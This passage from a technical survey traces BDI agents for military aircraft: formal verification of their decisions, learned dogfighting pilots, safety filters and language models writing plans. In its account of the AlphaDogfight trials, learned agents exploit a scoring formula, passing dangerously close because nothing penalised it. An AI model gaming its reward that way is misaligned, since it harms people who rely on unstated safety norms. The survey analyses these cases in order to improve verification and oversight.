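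*Planning from first principles* builds a new sequence out of basic actions. The interception library has no plan for a fighter that has a missile and a hostile contact but no radar lock. If the fighter has descriptions of the actions "turn towards the contact" and "search with radar", and the second can produce a lock, it can combine them to make Plan 1 applicable. It only has to plan a route to some situation that the library covers, not the whole interception.

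Building a new plan takes time. With 20 possible actions there are 64 million sequences of six steps, and although good planners avoid examining most of them, an opponent keeps moving while they search. The planner also depends on its descriptions of the actions. If they omit the friendly aircraft in the missile's path, it can build a new plan that fires past that aircraft. Some later designs let the agent revise the description of an action that has stopped working, which helps when a radar breaks but not when the descriptions leave out a relevant fact.

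The evidence for these languages is mainly definitions and proofs, which establish what an agent would do but not whether it would plan fast enough in combat. Hill and colleagues' helicopter commanders, which replanned during simulated battles, provide better practical evidence, but only for a limited number of plan repairs.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent may also need a goal that nobody has given it. CANPLAN2 has a "motivation library" of rules that link a belief to a goal. For example, a cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room when it believes that the room is dirty and it isn't busy. A patrol aircraft could adopt the goal of identifying any unknown ship that enters its area. This gives the agent some initiative, but a programmer has written both the belief and the goal in each rule. As a sensible precaution, a CANPLAN2 agent doesn't adopt a goal for which it has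 no relevant plan.

Researchers use the term *goal reasoning* for more ambitious designs, in which an agent notices that events do not match its expectations, looks for an explanation, and changes its goals accordingly. The company behind TacAir-Soar tried a limited form of this with its simulated pilots, which were Soar agents, not BDI agents. *Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models* (Nielsen, Beard and Lisse, 2003) describes how each pilot was given general expectations about flight, such as that its heading should change after it orders a turn. When an expectation failed, the pilot diagnosed the problem and tried to correct it.

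The pilot chose corrections using a simple model of how 11 quantities, including thrust, pitch, altitude and speed, affect one another. If it was flying too slowly, it could work backwards through the model to find that accelerating might help. It also counted how often each correction had worked and favoured the more successful ones. Soar's own learning mechanism, chunking, worked poorly for this task because it tended to store failed actions and could not easily learn to act and then wait ten seconds for the result.

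Nielsen and colleagues tested the pilots by deleting rules at random from a set of about 8,000, then running the same missions with and without the recovery system. In the first trials, which deleted fewer rules, the recovery system cut mission failures from 12.25 to 10 per cent. In later trials, with more deletions, it raised the success rate by about five percentage points. The gains were small because most of the errors, 95 per cent in the first trials and 86.5 per cent in the later ones, arose in planning before the mission or in communications, where the pilots could not detect them.

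The developers then added error detection for those two areas, along with the model of flight. In the 2003 trials the pilots recovered from every error in the areas covered, and overall the system was about four times as effective as before. This is the most encouraging practical result in this line of work, but the test was easier than a real surprise because the developers had written every deleted rule themselves. They knew what competent behaviour looked like and could design checks for it, whereas a situation they had not foreseen might not have set off any check. The developers expected aircraft would still fly into the ground at low level, accept wrong target coordinates, and circle endlessly while waiting to land at an airfield that was out of action.

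## Proving what an agent will choose, 2010–2026

When an agent can recover from failed plans, even a modest plan library can produce trillions of possible runs, far too many to test. From about 2010, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and colleagues at the University of Liverpool tried to cover every run by proof instead. They wanted to prove that the agent directing an uncrewed aircraft would never choose an action it believed to be dangerous, not that the aircraft would never crash.

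BDI agents suit this kind of proof because their beliefs, goals and plans are separate entries that another program can read. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) contrasts them with neural networks, which can also act autonomously but whose decisions are often opaque. A network that steers directly from camera images has no entry labelled "an aircraft is approaching", so it is hard even to state the property to be proved.

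Verifying a BDI agent also involves fewer cases than verifying the autopilot beneath it, because the agent's choices usually depend only on whether a value has passed some threshold. A computer can often try every combination of such yes-or-no inputs.

### Visiting every state

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state another program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds there. When the next step could go more than one way, such as when a sensor might or might not report something, the checker saves the current state, follows one branch and later returns for the other. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it stops and prints the steps that led there. If it checks every state without finding a violation, the property holds in every possible run.

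The checker can cover a huge number of runs because many of them pass through the same states, and it explores each state only once. Ten yes-or-no events in a row allow 1,024 runs, but if the agent returns to a common state after each event, there are only 31 states to visit. If the agent instead remembers how every event turned out, the runs never rejoin, and the number of new states doubles with each event. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this "state space explosion" as something users of model checkers must take care to avoid.

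The Liverpool group's checker, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. It runs the agent's actual program, written in the BDI language Gwendolen, so the proof doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simplified copy. The researchers replaced the sensors with code that supplies inputs at random, and AJPF checks every possible selection. The proof therefore assumes very little about how the world behaves, as long as the list of possible inputs is complete.

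The properties combine time with the agent's mental entries. For example:

always (BEL(taxiing) → BEL(cleared to taxi))

This means that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi. Other operators refer to its goals, intentions and actions.

### The rules of the air

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked an agent with 44 plans against three of the British Rules of the Air. An aircraft meeting another head-on must turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. They chose the first two partly because those rules can conflict.

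To test whether the model checker AJPF would catch an ordinary programming mistake, researchers removed collision avoidance's priority over navigation. The agent then began a right turn to avoid an aircraft and followed it with a left turn to stay on its route, and AJPF found the fault. A conventional model checker took only milliseconds per rule to check a simpler version of the agent without beliefs or goals, whereas checking the BDI version took minutes or hours.

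Finding a planted fault is an easy test, since the researchers knew it was there. In 2014, Webster, Cameron and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, which checked a larger agent against 23 properties. About a third came from the Rules of the Air and most of the rest from interviews about "airmanship", the things a competent pilot does that the rules leave out. One property required the agent to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission was complete, which would seem absurdly obvious to a human pilot.

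Another property required the agent to delete each fuel reading eventually. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes, after 28 states. The agent asked for its fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore approach an airport with both the reading from before take-off and the current one still stored, and approve a route using the wrong figure. Flight simulation had missed the fault because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. After the programmers added the missing deletion to one plan, AJPF checked 365 states in just under two hours and found no error.

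AJPF found a case that nobody had tested, but only because someone had required that old fuel readings disappear. A model checker can search for violations of a property, but it cannot identify which properties matter. The Rules of the Air don't supply a complete list of properties either. They run to about 15,000 words, many of the rules can be read in several ways, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) judges that formalising all of them would be impractical.

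### How much of the world to include

Some rules involve distances, which a yes-or-no input cannot express. To check that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues gave AJPF a simple model of two aircraft on a head-on course. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the rule held at every range.

The closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. The original model had the aircraft turning instantly. When the model was given a realistic rate of turn, its figure fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. The error did no harm here because the margin was large. But if the original model had given 600 feet with the same error, AJPF would have approved a manoeuvre that broke the rule.

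Leaving the physics out of a model can cause false alarms. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a Soar agent that helps a pilot deal with faulty sensors. The researchers translated the agent for a model checker and proved that it never switches sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. When they omitted the aircraft's dynamics, the checker reported impossible failures, such as an aircraft at full throttle whose altitude stayed at zero. These false alarms waste time but are fairly safe. Webster and colleagues point out that a detailed model is riskier in one respect, because if no simulated aircraft approaches head-on, the checker never examines the agent's response to one.

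### A proof that holds while the aircraft crashes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster state that their guarantees cover an agent's decisions but not the effects of those decisions. They prove that the agent never knowingly chooses a forbidden act, but not that its beliefs are true or that the model of its surroundings is complete.

The 2014 agent satisfied this property:

always (BEL(intruder) → eventually BEL(emergency avoidance under way))

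If the sensor misses an approaching glider, the agent never believes there is an intruder. The "if" part of the formula is then false at every moment, so the formula stays true even when the aircraft hits the glider. AJPF explored the branch in which the sensor reports nothing, but that branch does not distinguish an empty sky from an undetected glider.

A collision is possible even when the sensor works. The proof assumes that the route planner always finds a path clear of other aircraft, and a second glider to the right could make that assumption false. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that began its turn too late would still satisfy the formula.

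Turning right, as the rule requires, is sometimes the wrong response to an oncoming aircraft. Webster and colleagues considered one that drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. If the agent then turns right, both aircraft move to the same side. They added plans for judging the other pilot's intention, and verified that the agent turned left when it believed the other aircraft would. This is better airmanship, but it breaks the property they had proved earlier. The agent can also now mistake a wing dropped by a gust for a sign of a turn.

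Proving what an agent will choose requires people to write down their assumptions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) proves that a rescue robot on a three-by-three grid visits every square if it never believes it has seen a survivor. Proving that it finds the survivor required the further assumptions that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays still. Readers can see from these assumptions that the robot may never find a survivor who crawls into a square it has already searched.

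They also checked agents for formation-flying satellites. The agents' program had already passed tests in simulation and on a physical test rig, but checking led them to add plans for cases where information changed quickly, such as when a report of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had abandoned its manoeuvre. For one of the stronger properties, they could let only one of the three thrusters fail, because including the others made the search too large.

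### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a professional drives the leading vehicle and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, gave each vehicle a BDI agent to handle joining and leaving. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader. The leader tells the vehicle that will be behind it to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the gap is open, the leader agrees, and the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle closer, and automatic steering starts when it is within 20 metres of the one in front.

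One property was that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes the leader has agreed. Checking this rules out an agent that changes lane first and gets permission afterwards, because the checker also explores the run in which the same early lane change happens and permission never comes.

Checking a single vehicle's agent took about 12 hours, so checking a whole platoon this way was out of the question. AJPF could not handle deadlines either. Kamali and colleagues therefore split the problem:

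1. They checked each agent's real program against surroundings that could respond at any time. Such surroundings include everything the real ones might do, so a property that holds there also holds on the road.
2. They replaced the agents with simplified models, kept the timing, and checked a leader and three followers with another tool, Uppaal. This took less than three seconds.
3. They proved that the two results could be combined.

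The second step relies on hand-built models, though the researchers tested them against the agent program. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added road space to the verification. A vehicle claims room in the next lane and turns the claim into a reservation once it decides the move is safe.

The table gives the size of some of these searches. The counts are only roughly comparable, because the programs and computers differed.

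| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite with no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, any thruster may break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Leader of a satellite group changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Uncrewed aircraft, fuel readings | 365 | 1 hour 59 minutes |
| One platoon vehicle | not reported | about 12 hours |

The platoon agent that AJPF checked had no procedures for handling late messages. Its designers wanted procedures to keep the platoon safe during delays and to dissolve it when a delay was too long, but adding them enlarged the search so much that AJPF could no longer verify anything. The omission was serious because a platoon on a motorway would meet late and lost messages, as the simulated helicopter companies did.

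### Adding probabilities

In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Fisher said his group could verify an agent's reasoning or verify probabilities, but not yet both together. Probabilities matter because a pilot accepts that a sensor sometimes misses things and wants to know how often. Fisher wanted to prove, for example, that a robot that is asked something has at least an 80 per cent chance of believing it has been asked and intending to reply within 30 seconds. He also advised keeping the agent as small as possible, since verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible.

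*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a script that translates the agent program, in some tens of milliseconds, into a model for PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The model has a variable for every belief and every plan. A designer can then use PRISM to find, for instance, the highest probability that "go left" and "go right" ever run at the same time. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) proposes getting the probabilities for such a model from small simulations of individual actions.

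The answers depend on those figures and on how they combine. Suppose a sensor misses a glider on one scan in ten and has six scans before a collision becomes unavoidable. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is one in a million. If the sensor instead misses one in ten gliders on every scan because of their shape or colour, the chance is one in ten. Both calculations can be correct under their own assumptions, so somebody has to find out which assumption fits the real sensor.

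### Running the same agent in simulation and in use

Simulation can test what the proofs leave out, but BDI developers have often had to rewrite an agent for the simulator or maintain two versions of it. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues argue in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) that the simulator should run the same specification that developers will later deploy. Unexpected behavior after deployment would then suggest a problem in the model of the surroundings, since the agent is the same.

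For the same agent to run both in a simulator and on a real platform, it must not read the computer's clock or generate random numbers directly. Instead, it gets the time, random numbers, sensor readings and messages through an interface, and either the simulator or the real platform supplies them. Baiardi and colleagues built a prototype by joining JaKtA, a BDI programming framework, to Alchemist, a general-purpose simulator.

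Baiardi and colleagues ran the same agent specification at different levels of timing detail in a simulated task for several drones, and found that the choice of level could produce misleading results. If a drone sees a gap, takes a second to choose a plan and then flies into the gap, it may hit another drone that entered in the meantime. A simple simulator misses this collision because it treats a complete cycle of sensing, choosing and acting as one event, during which nothing else can happen. Treating the three phases as separate events lets the collision appear, but requires more computing.

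The satellite and platoon proofs had both made the simplifying assumption that reasoning is practically instantaneous. Detailed simulation therefore complements them well, though it covers only a sample of the possible runs.

### How far the checked agents have got

None of these projects reports using a checked BDI agent in a vehicle in regular service. The aircraft flew only in simulation. The satellites stayed in a test facility, and the platoon agents drove in a racing simulator and on small outdoor rovers. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applies Gwendolen and AJPF to a road vehicle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a BDI agent to make a robot's main decisions, partly because AJPF can check the code that will run.

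Industry may use similar designs under other names. Fisher told Muehlhauser that aerospace and automotive engineers increasingly put high-level decisions in a separate module, but his evidence came only from conversations.

Regulation was one obstacle. In 2014, Webster and colleagues wrote that manufacturers wanted definite rules before investing in autonomous civil aircraft, while regulators hesitated to write rules for aircraft that nobody yet flew routinely. Regulators assume that a qualified pilot of a conventional aircraft will try to fly safely. The Liverpool proofs could replace that assumption for an agent, but a manufacturer would still have to show separately that the sensors, the planner and the flight controls work.

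## Learned pilots and machine-written plans, 2016–2026

While the Liverpool group was proving properties of hand-written plans, other researchers built simulated pilots that developed their own tactics. An early success in 2016 used "genetic fuzzy trees". A fuzzy rule has conditions that can be partly true, so an enemy can count as "close" to a degree of 0.7. A genetic method creates many versions of a set of rules, keeps those that do best in simulated fights, and varies them to make the next generation. One such agent defeated a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons school in a simulator, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). People still decide what the rules can mention, but they don't need a pilot to specify the exact point at which to retreat.

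Other programs calculated their manoeuvres using game theory or dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working back from its possible endings. Like Simari and Parsons in Tileworld, their designers found that exact solutions took too long to compute, and many simplified their models of the aircraft or the choice of moves.

Reinforcement learning does not require listing every possible situation. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The trained network is a policy, like the tables in the Tileworld comparison, but it can also produce an action for a situation that did not occur in training. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) cites applications to long-range tactics, dogfights and pilot training.

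### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA tested learned pilots in public in August 2020. Eight teams had spent less than a year developing agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one dogfights. DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the contest, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022).

The agents fought only with guns. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, projecting from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

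(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. Each agent set its stick, rudder and throttle positions 50 times a second. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and health. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the trials.

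| Match on the final day | Result |
|---|---|
| Heron Systems against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems against an F-16 pilot | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin against an F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent, firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it sometimes passed within 100 feet, whereas training rules normally keep pilots 500 feet apart. That distance prevents collisions and, in combat, keeps a pilot from flying through the wreckage of an aircraft he has just hit. The scoring formula included neither danger, so the agent had no incentive to learn to avoid them.

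The formula also helps explain the result of the final. If two aircraft close head-on at a steady speed and one keeps its gun on the other from 3,000 feet to 500, the last 300 feet, from 800 to 500, make up 12 per cent of the distance but produce about 23 per cent of the damage. Lockheed's agent tended to stop attacking at about 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next pass. It landed 7 per cent more shots than Heron's agent, but from further away, and did less damage with each.

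Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's agent, suspect that they trained this habit into it by accident. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during training to give the agent more practice at shooting, which made quick victories rare. The agent also had no information about its opponent's remaining health, so it let nearly beaten opponents escape. A pilot could have found the same mistake in a plan library by reading a line such as "break off at 800 feet", but Lockheed's engineers had to infer it from the way the agent flew.

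The human matches are strong evidence that learned agents could outshoot a very good pilot under these rules, but much weaker evidence about air combat. Each agent flew only five fights, with guns, against a pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft turn. In the last fight against Heron, the pilot survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight. The agent still won, so it could handle at least some change in an opponent's tactics.

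The trials did not directly compare learned agents with a plan library. The organisers' best hand-written opponent was a small program that recognised the state of the fight and gave a scripted response, such as slowing sharply to make an enemy closing from behind overshoot. The organisers rated it a novice pilot and their own self-taught agent an expert, but the libraries behind SWARMM and TacAir-Soar were much larger than this program. SoarTech, the company that had put TacAir-Soar into military use, was among the four teams that did not reach the final day. The entries ranged from rule-based systems to pure machine learning, and DeMay and colleagues do not state which approach SoarTech took.

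### How an expert changes a learned pilot

Lockheed's agent was structured much like a BDI agent. Ten times a second, a "policy selector" chose one of three trained behaviours. One behaviour tried to get into a controlling position behind the opponent, and the other two attacked from any angle, one aggressively and one conservatively. Against every test opponent, the combination won at least as often as any of the three behaviours alone. But the selector was itself a neural network, so an analyst could record which behaviour it chose but could not read a context condition that explained the choice.

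The engineers put pilots' knowledge into the agent through its rewards. They wrote a formula for each thing they wanted, such as being behind the opponent or staying off the ground, and added the results. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the engineers adjusted the formulas. Training one behaviour then took up to a month, and training the selector up to a week. Rao and Georgeff had reported changing a tactic in a BDI system in less than a day.

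The effects of an edit were also harder to confine. In one version, the engineers removed the selector's penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low, and used a positioning behaviour that had been trained for a fourth week. Over 100 fights against each of three opponents, wins minus losses fell from 134 for the earlier version to 91 for the new one. More than half of the drop came against one opponent, which fought conservatively. The engineers could measure this effect, but they could not have predicted from the edited formula where it would occur.

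A plan library can also enforce fixed limits. A programmer can write a plan that always climbs when the aircraft is below 1,300 feet and overrides every other plan. Lockheed's engineers instead used a penalty that rose steeply around that height, which discouraged low flying but did not rule it out. The version they entered in the contest never hit the 1,000-foot floor in its 300 test fights, but a pilot that broke the limit in an average of one fight in 100 would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a clean record.

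Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on two types of graphics processor. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places during training. BDI agents can also be sensitive to small numerical differences when a value is close to a threshold, but an analyst can list the thresholds and test both sides of each.

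### Flying the X-62A

In December 2022, learned agents began flying a real fighter, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Agents from four developers flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, counts 12 flights that month, including long-range fights by agents from a separate programme. Results differed somewhat from those in simulation, as the ACE programme's manager had expected.

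The agents needed new limits before they could fight a crewed aircraft. The simulations had no rule against turning so hard that the airframe broke, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Washington Times (2024) reports that no one had yet trained the agent that won in simulation to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Programmers leave similar gaps in plan libraries. An expert would probably not think to mention that a pilot should avoid breaking the aircraft, and an agent will not learn this in a simulator that lets the aircraft survive.

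In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) puts the closest approach at 2,000 feet, with the aircraft travelling at 1,200 miles per hour. Two safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never did so during the dogfights.

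Officials would not disclose who won. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). James Valpiani, the commandant of the test pilot school, defined trust as achieving the aims of a fight while keeping to the norms that human pilots learn. DARPA said the aircraft never violated those norms, according to Breaking Defense. But the public evidence is about safe flying, and almost none of it shows how well the agents fought. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, according to Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024).

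The flights also weakened the argument that only a plan library can be changed quickly. Engineers retrained the agents daily and loaded the new versions by the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They could also load new software while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions in the air. The effort shifted from making changes to checking them, because retraining can alter an agent's behaviour in situations the engineers were not trying to affect.

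The agents still had better information than a pilot at war would have. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's work had not included real sensors, uncooperative opponents or any mission beyond air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since begun testing with real sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, in which the agents located their targets with an infrared sensor. Pilots remain on board for safety, and the test school has received more than 30 proposals for further trials in 2027 and 2028, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

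### Limits outside the network

Engineers can also put the limits in a separate program that sits between the pilot and the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes such a safety filter. It works roughly as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it switched to a simple backup manoeuvre, such as turning away from a boundary.
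3. If that path stays well within the limits, the filter lets the command through.
4. As the margin shrinks, the filter changes the command more and more to keep the backup available.

The filter kept a neural-network controller within its limits in a simulation of the X-62A. A version of the filter flew on the real aircraft in September 2024, but with a human pilot at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Those attempts were a demanding test, but a learned agent might approach a limit in ways a person would not.

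The filter restores some of the predictability of a hand-written plan, since people choose the limits and can read them. It can enforce only limits on the aircraft's motion, such as a minimum height, a boundary or a minimum distance from other aircraft, so an agent could still attack the wrong target while staying within them.

### When experts' rules did no better

Australian researchers have tested hand-written rules against learned ones in a different military task. In *SWAR*, Balasoiu, Honhaga and colleagues (2025), including a researcher from the Defence Science and Technology Group, DSTO's successor, simulated two teams of seven units, each with one unit as its headquarters. In the first experiment the radio network could not carry every message, so each unit on the blue side had to choose what to send. The researchers compared four rules for making that choice, running each ten times.

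| Rule for choosing messages | Blue units lost | Red units lost |
|---|---|---|
| All messages equal | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Enemy positions first | 60.6% | 54.0% |
| Experts' rule, which changes in combat | 76.6% | 71.5% |
| All equal until combat, then the experts' rule | 77.0% | 70.3% |

Military experts had advised that reports on a unit's own condition matter most in combat, because they let headquarters order a retreat before the enemy destroys the unit. Rules based on this advice saved no more blue units than having no priorities. Giving priority to enemy positions saved the most blue units but destroyed the fewest enemies. The experts' rules did slightly better on blue losses per red loss, at 1.07 against 1.12.

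The simulator may partly explain the experts' poor result. Balasoiu and colleagues state in one place that a unit in combat can obey an order to retreat, but in another that units cannot move while in combat. If the second statement is correct, prompt reports could not have saved anyone, and the experts' advice was useless in the simulator even though it was sound for a real battlefield.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose the messages. Agents gained a point for each unit of damage to the enemy and lost one for each unit of damage to their own side. The best learned policy scored 15.3, compared with 6.6 for the best simple rule, which sent the newest message first. Another learned policy scored only 4.6. This experiment used a simpler scenario with a stationary enemy, and its results do not include the experts' rules. The results, which the researchers call preliminary,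 show that learning can beat simple rules in this task, but not that it would beat experts who could revise their advice after watching the simulation.

In pilot training, a simulated enemy often should not aim to win. Källström, Granlund and Heintz note in *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents* that research on reinforcement learning for air combat has concentrated on finding the best manoeuvres, not on training value. In their example, a human playing the enemy considers what the trainees need to learn before deciding whether to press an attack. An agent rewarded only for shooting down trainees has no incentive to do this, and would probably beat a beginner in seconds and teach very little.

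Källström and colleagues still see a strong case for learning, because instructors often lack the skills to write an agent's behaviour, and a training base may wait a long time for specialists elsewhere to update it. The Tactics Development Framework addressed the same shortage of skills by making plans easier for experts to read and draw. Learning could remove the need to write plans, but the instructor would then have to express the aim of a lesson as a reward, and an opponent's decisions would be harder to explain in the debriefing.

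### Two ways to fail

The interception library described earlier had no plan for a fighter with a missile and a hostile contact but no radar lock. In that situation the goal fails, and other software can detect the failure and alert a pilot. A learned agent would keep moving the stick and throttle 50 times a second. Its action might well be good, since networks often handle cases that lie between the ones they trained on, an advantage over a library whose author had to foresee each case. But its output would look the same whether or not the situation was familiar, so engineers would have to build a separate detector for unfamiliar situations.

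Plan-based and learned agents can both fail without warning when their design omits a relevant fact. The interception plans let a fighter shoot past a friendly aircraft, and a learned agent would make the same mistake if its training never included friendly aircraft. A programmer can correct the plan-based agent by adding a condition to one plan, while engineers would have to add friendly aircraft to the simulator, choose a penalty and retrain the learned agent.

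Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. A BDI agent also fails a task when its library has no applicable plans left, whereas a capable model may find a way around the rules and must refrain from using it. Neither kind of stopping is automatically safe in flight, because an aircraft with no plan still needs an autopilot and somewhere to go.

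### Language models as authors of plans

A language model can help a BDI agent at several points, but researchers have concentrated on using it to supply plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) reviews 62 works, of which 51 are on generating plans. One is Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft. It stores the skills it acquires as text, in effect a plan library that grows while the agent runs, so it can end up with plans that no person foresaw. Voyager can also retry a new skill that fails because it is playing a game, whereas a fighter aircraft with one missile cannot repeat a failed shot.

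Agents can also use language models to choose among plans that people have written. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans, including their context conditions, in a restricted form of English. A language-inference model then checks whether each condition follows from the agent's beliefs. For example, a plan might require that "the enemy has not noticed us" when the agent believes that "the contact is flying straight with its radar off". An ordinary interpreter would not match the two sentences unless a programmer had linked them, but the inference model might, which would let the agent use the plan.

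Using an inference model lets a plan library cover more situations, but makes the library's limits less predictable. The model may infer that an enemy flying straight has not noticed the fighter. An enemy that has noticed it may fly straight on purpose. A programmer would have to write a rule to link these beliefs, and a pilot could read and reject that rule. An inference model makes the link only while the agent is running, so a pilot cannot review it beforehand. Developers can still change a plan by editing its text, without retraining the model.

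*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) cites both the BDI literature and newer systems that combine language models with conventional planners. In one of these, LLM+P, the language model translates a description in ordinary language into a formal planning problem, and a conventional planner solves it. The planner's answer is correct for the problem it receives, so the main risk is a bad translation. If a commander says "get the column across tonight" and the model leaves out "tonight", the planner may produce a valid plan that gets the column across too late.

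*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) proposes a way to generate AgentSpeak plans without a language model. The method starts from goals written in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents is able to bring about whatever the others do. For example, a goal might be that two blue fighters can ensure that they identify a contact, however it manoeuvres. The method also takes account of agents that may compete or cooperate. Such guarantees are attractive for air combat, but they cover only the enemy moves included in the model.

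Language models can also put an agent's choices into words. This is fairly safe if the model only rephrases the interpreter's record of which event, beliefs and context condition led to a plan. If the model works only from the agent's movements, it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, as a pilot may when explaining a skill he uses unconsciously.

There appears to be no published trial in which a language model wrote plans for a BDI fighter pilot, so the success rate is unknown. Nielsen and colleagues' experiment on TacAir-Soar suggests how to run one. An experimenter could delete plans from a working library, ask a model to replace them, and fly the repaired agent against opponents that the model's developers had not seen. The experimenter should record how often the new plans apply, how often they succeed, and how often they do something an expert would forbid.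 Forbidden actions need their own count because a mission can succeed despite a dangerous shot past a friendly aircraft, if the missile happens to go to the right target.

A model that usually writes sound plans may still produce a library with faulty ones. Suppose nine out of ten of its plans are sound and the library needs 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 12 per cent. If a pilot reads the plans and corrects eight out of ten faulty ones, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. A pilot can do this because the plans are readable. Engineers could also run a model checker on the finished library, as the Liverpool group did with hand-written plans.

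Both checks take time. A pilot might need an afternoon to read 20 plans, and a model checker can take hours even for a small agent. A team preparing a plan library before a mission has time for both. A fighter that received a new plan from a model during an engagement would have to use it unchecked, with much the same risk as a fighter flown by a learned policy in a situation its training had not covered.
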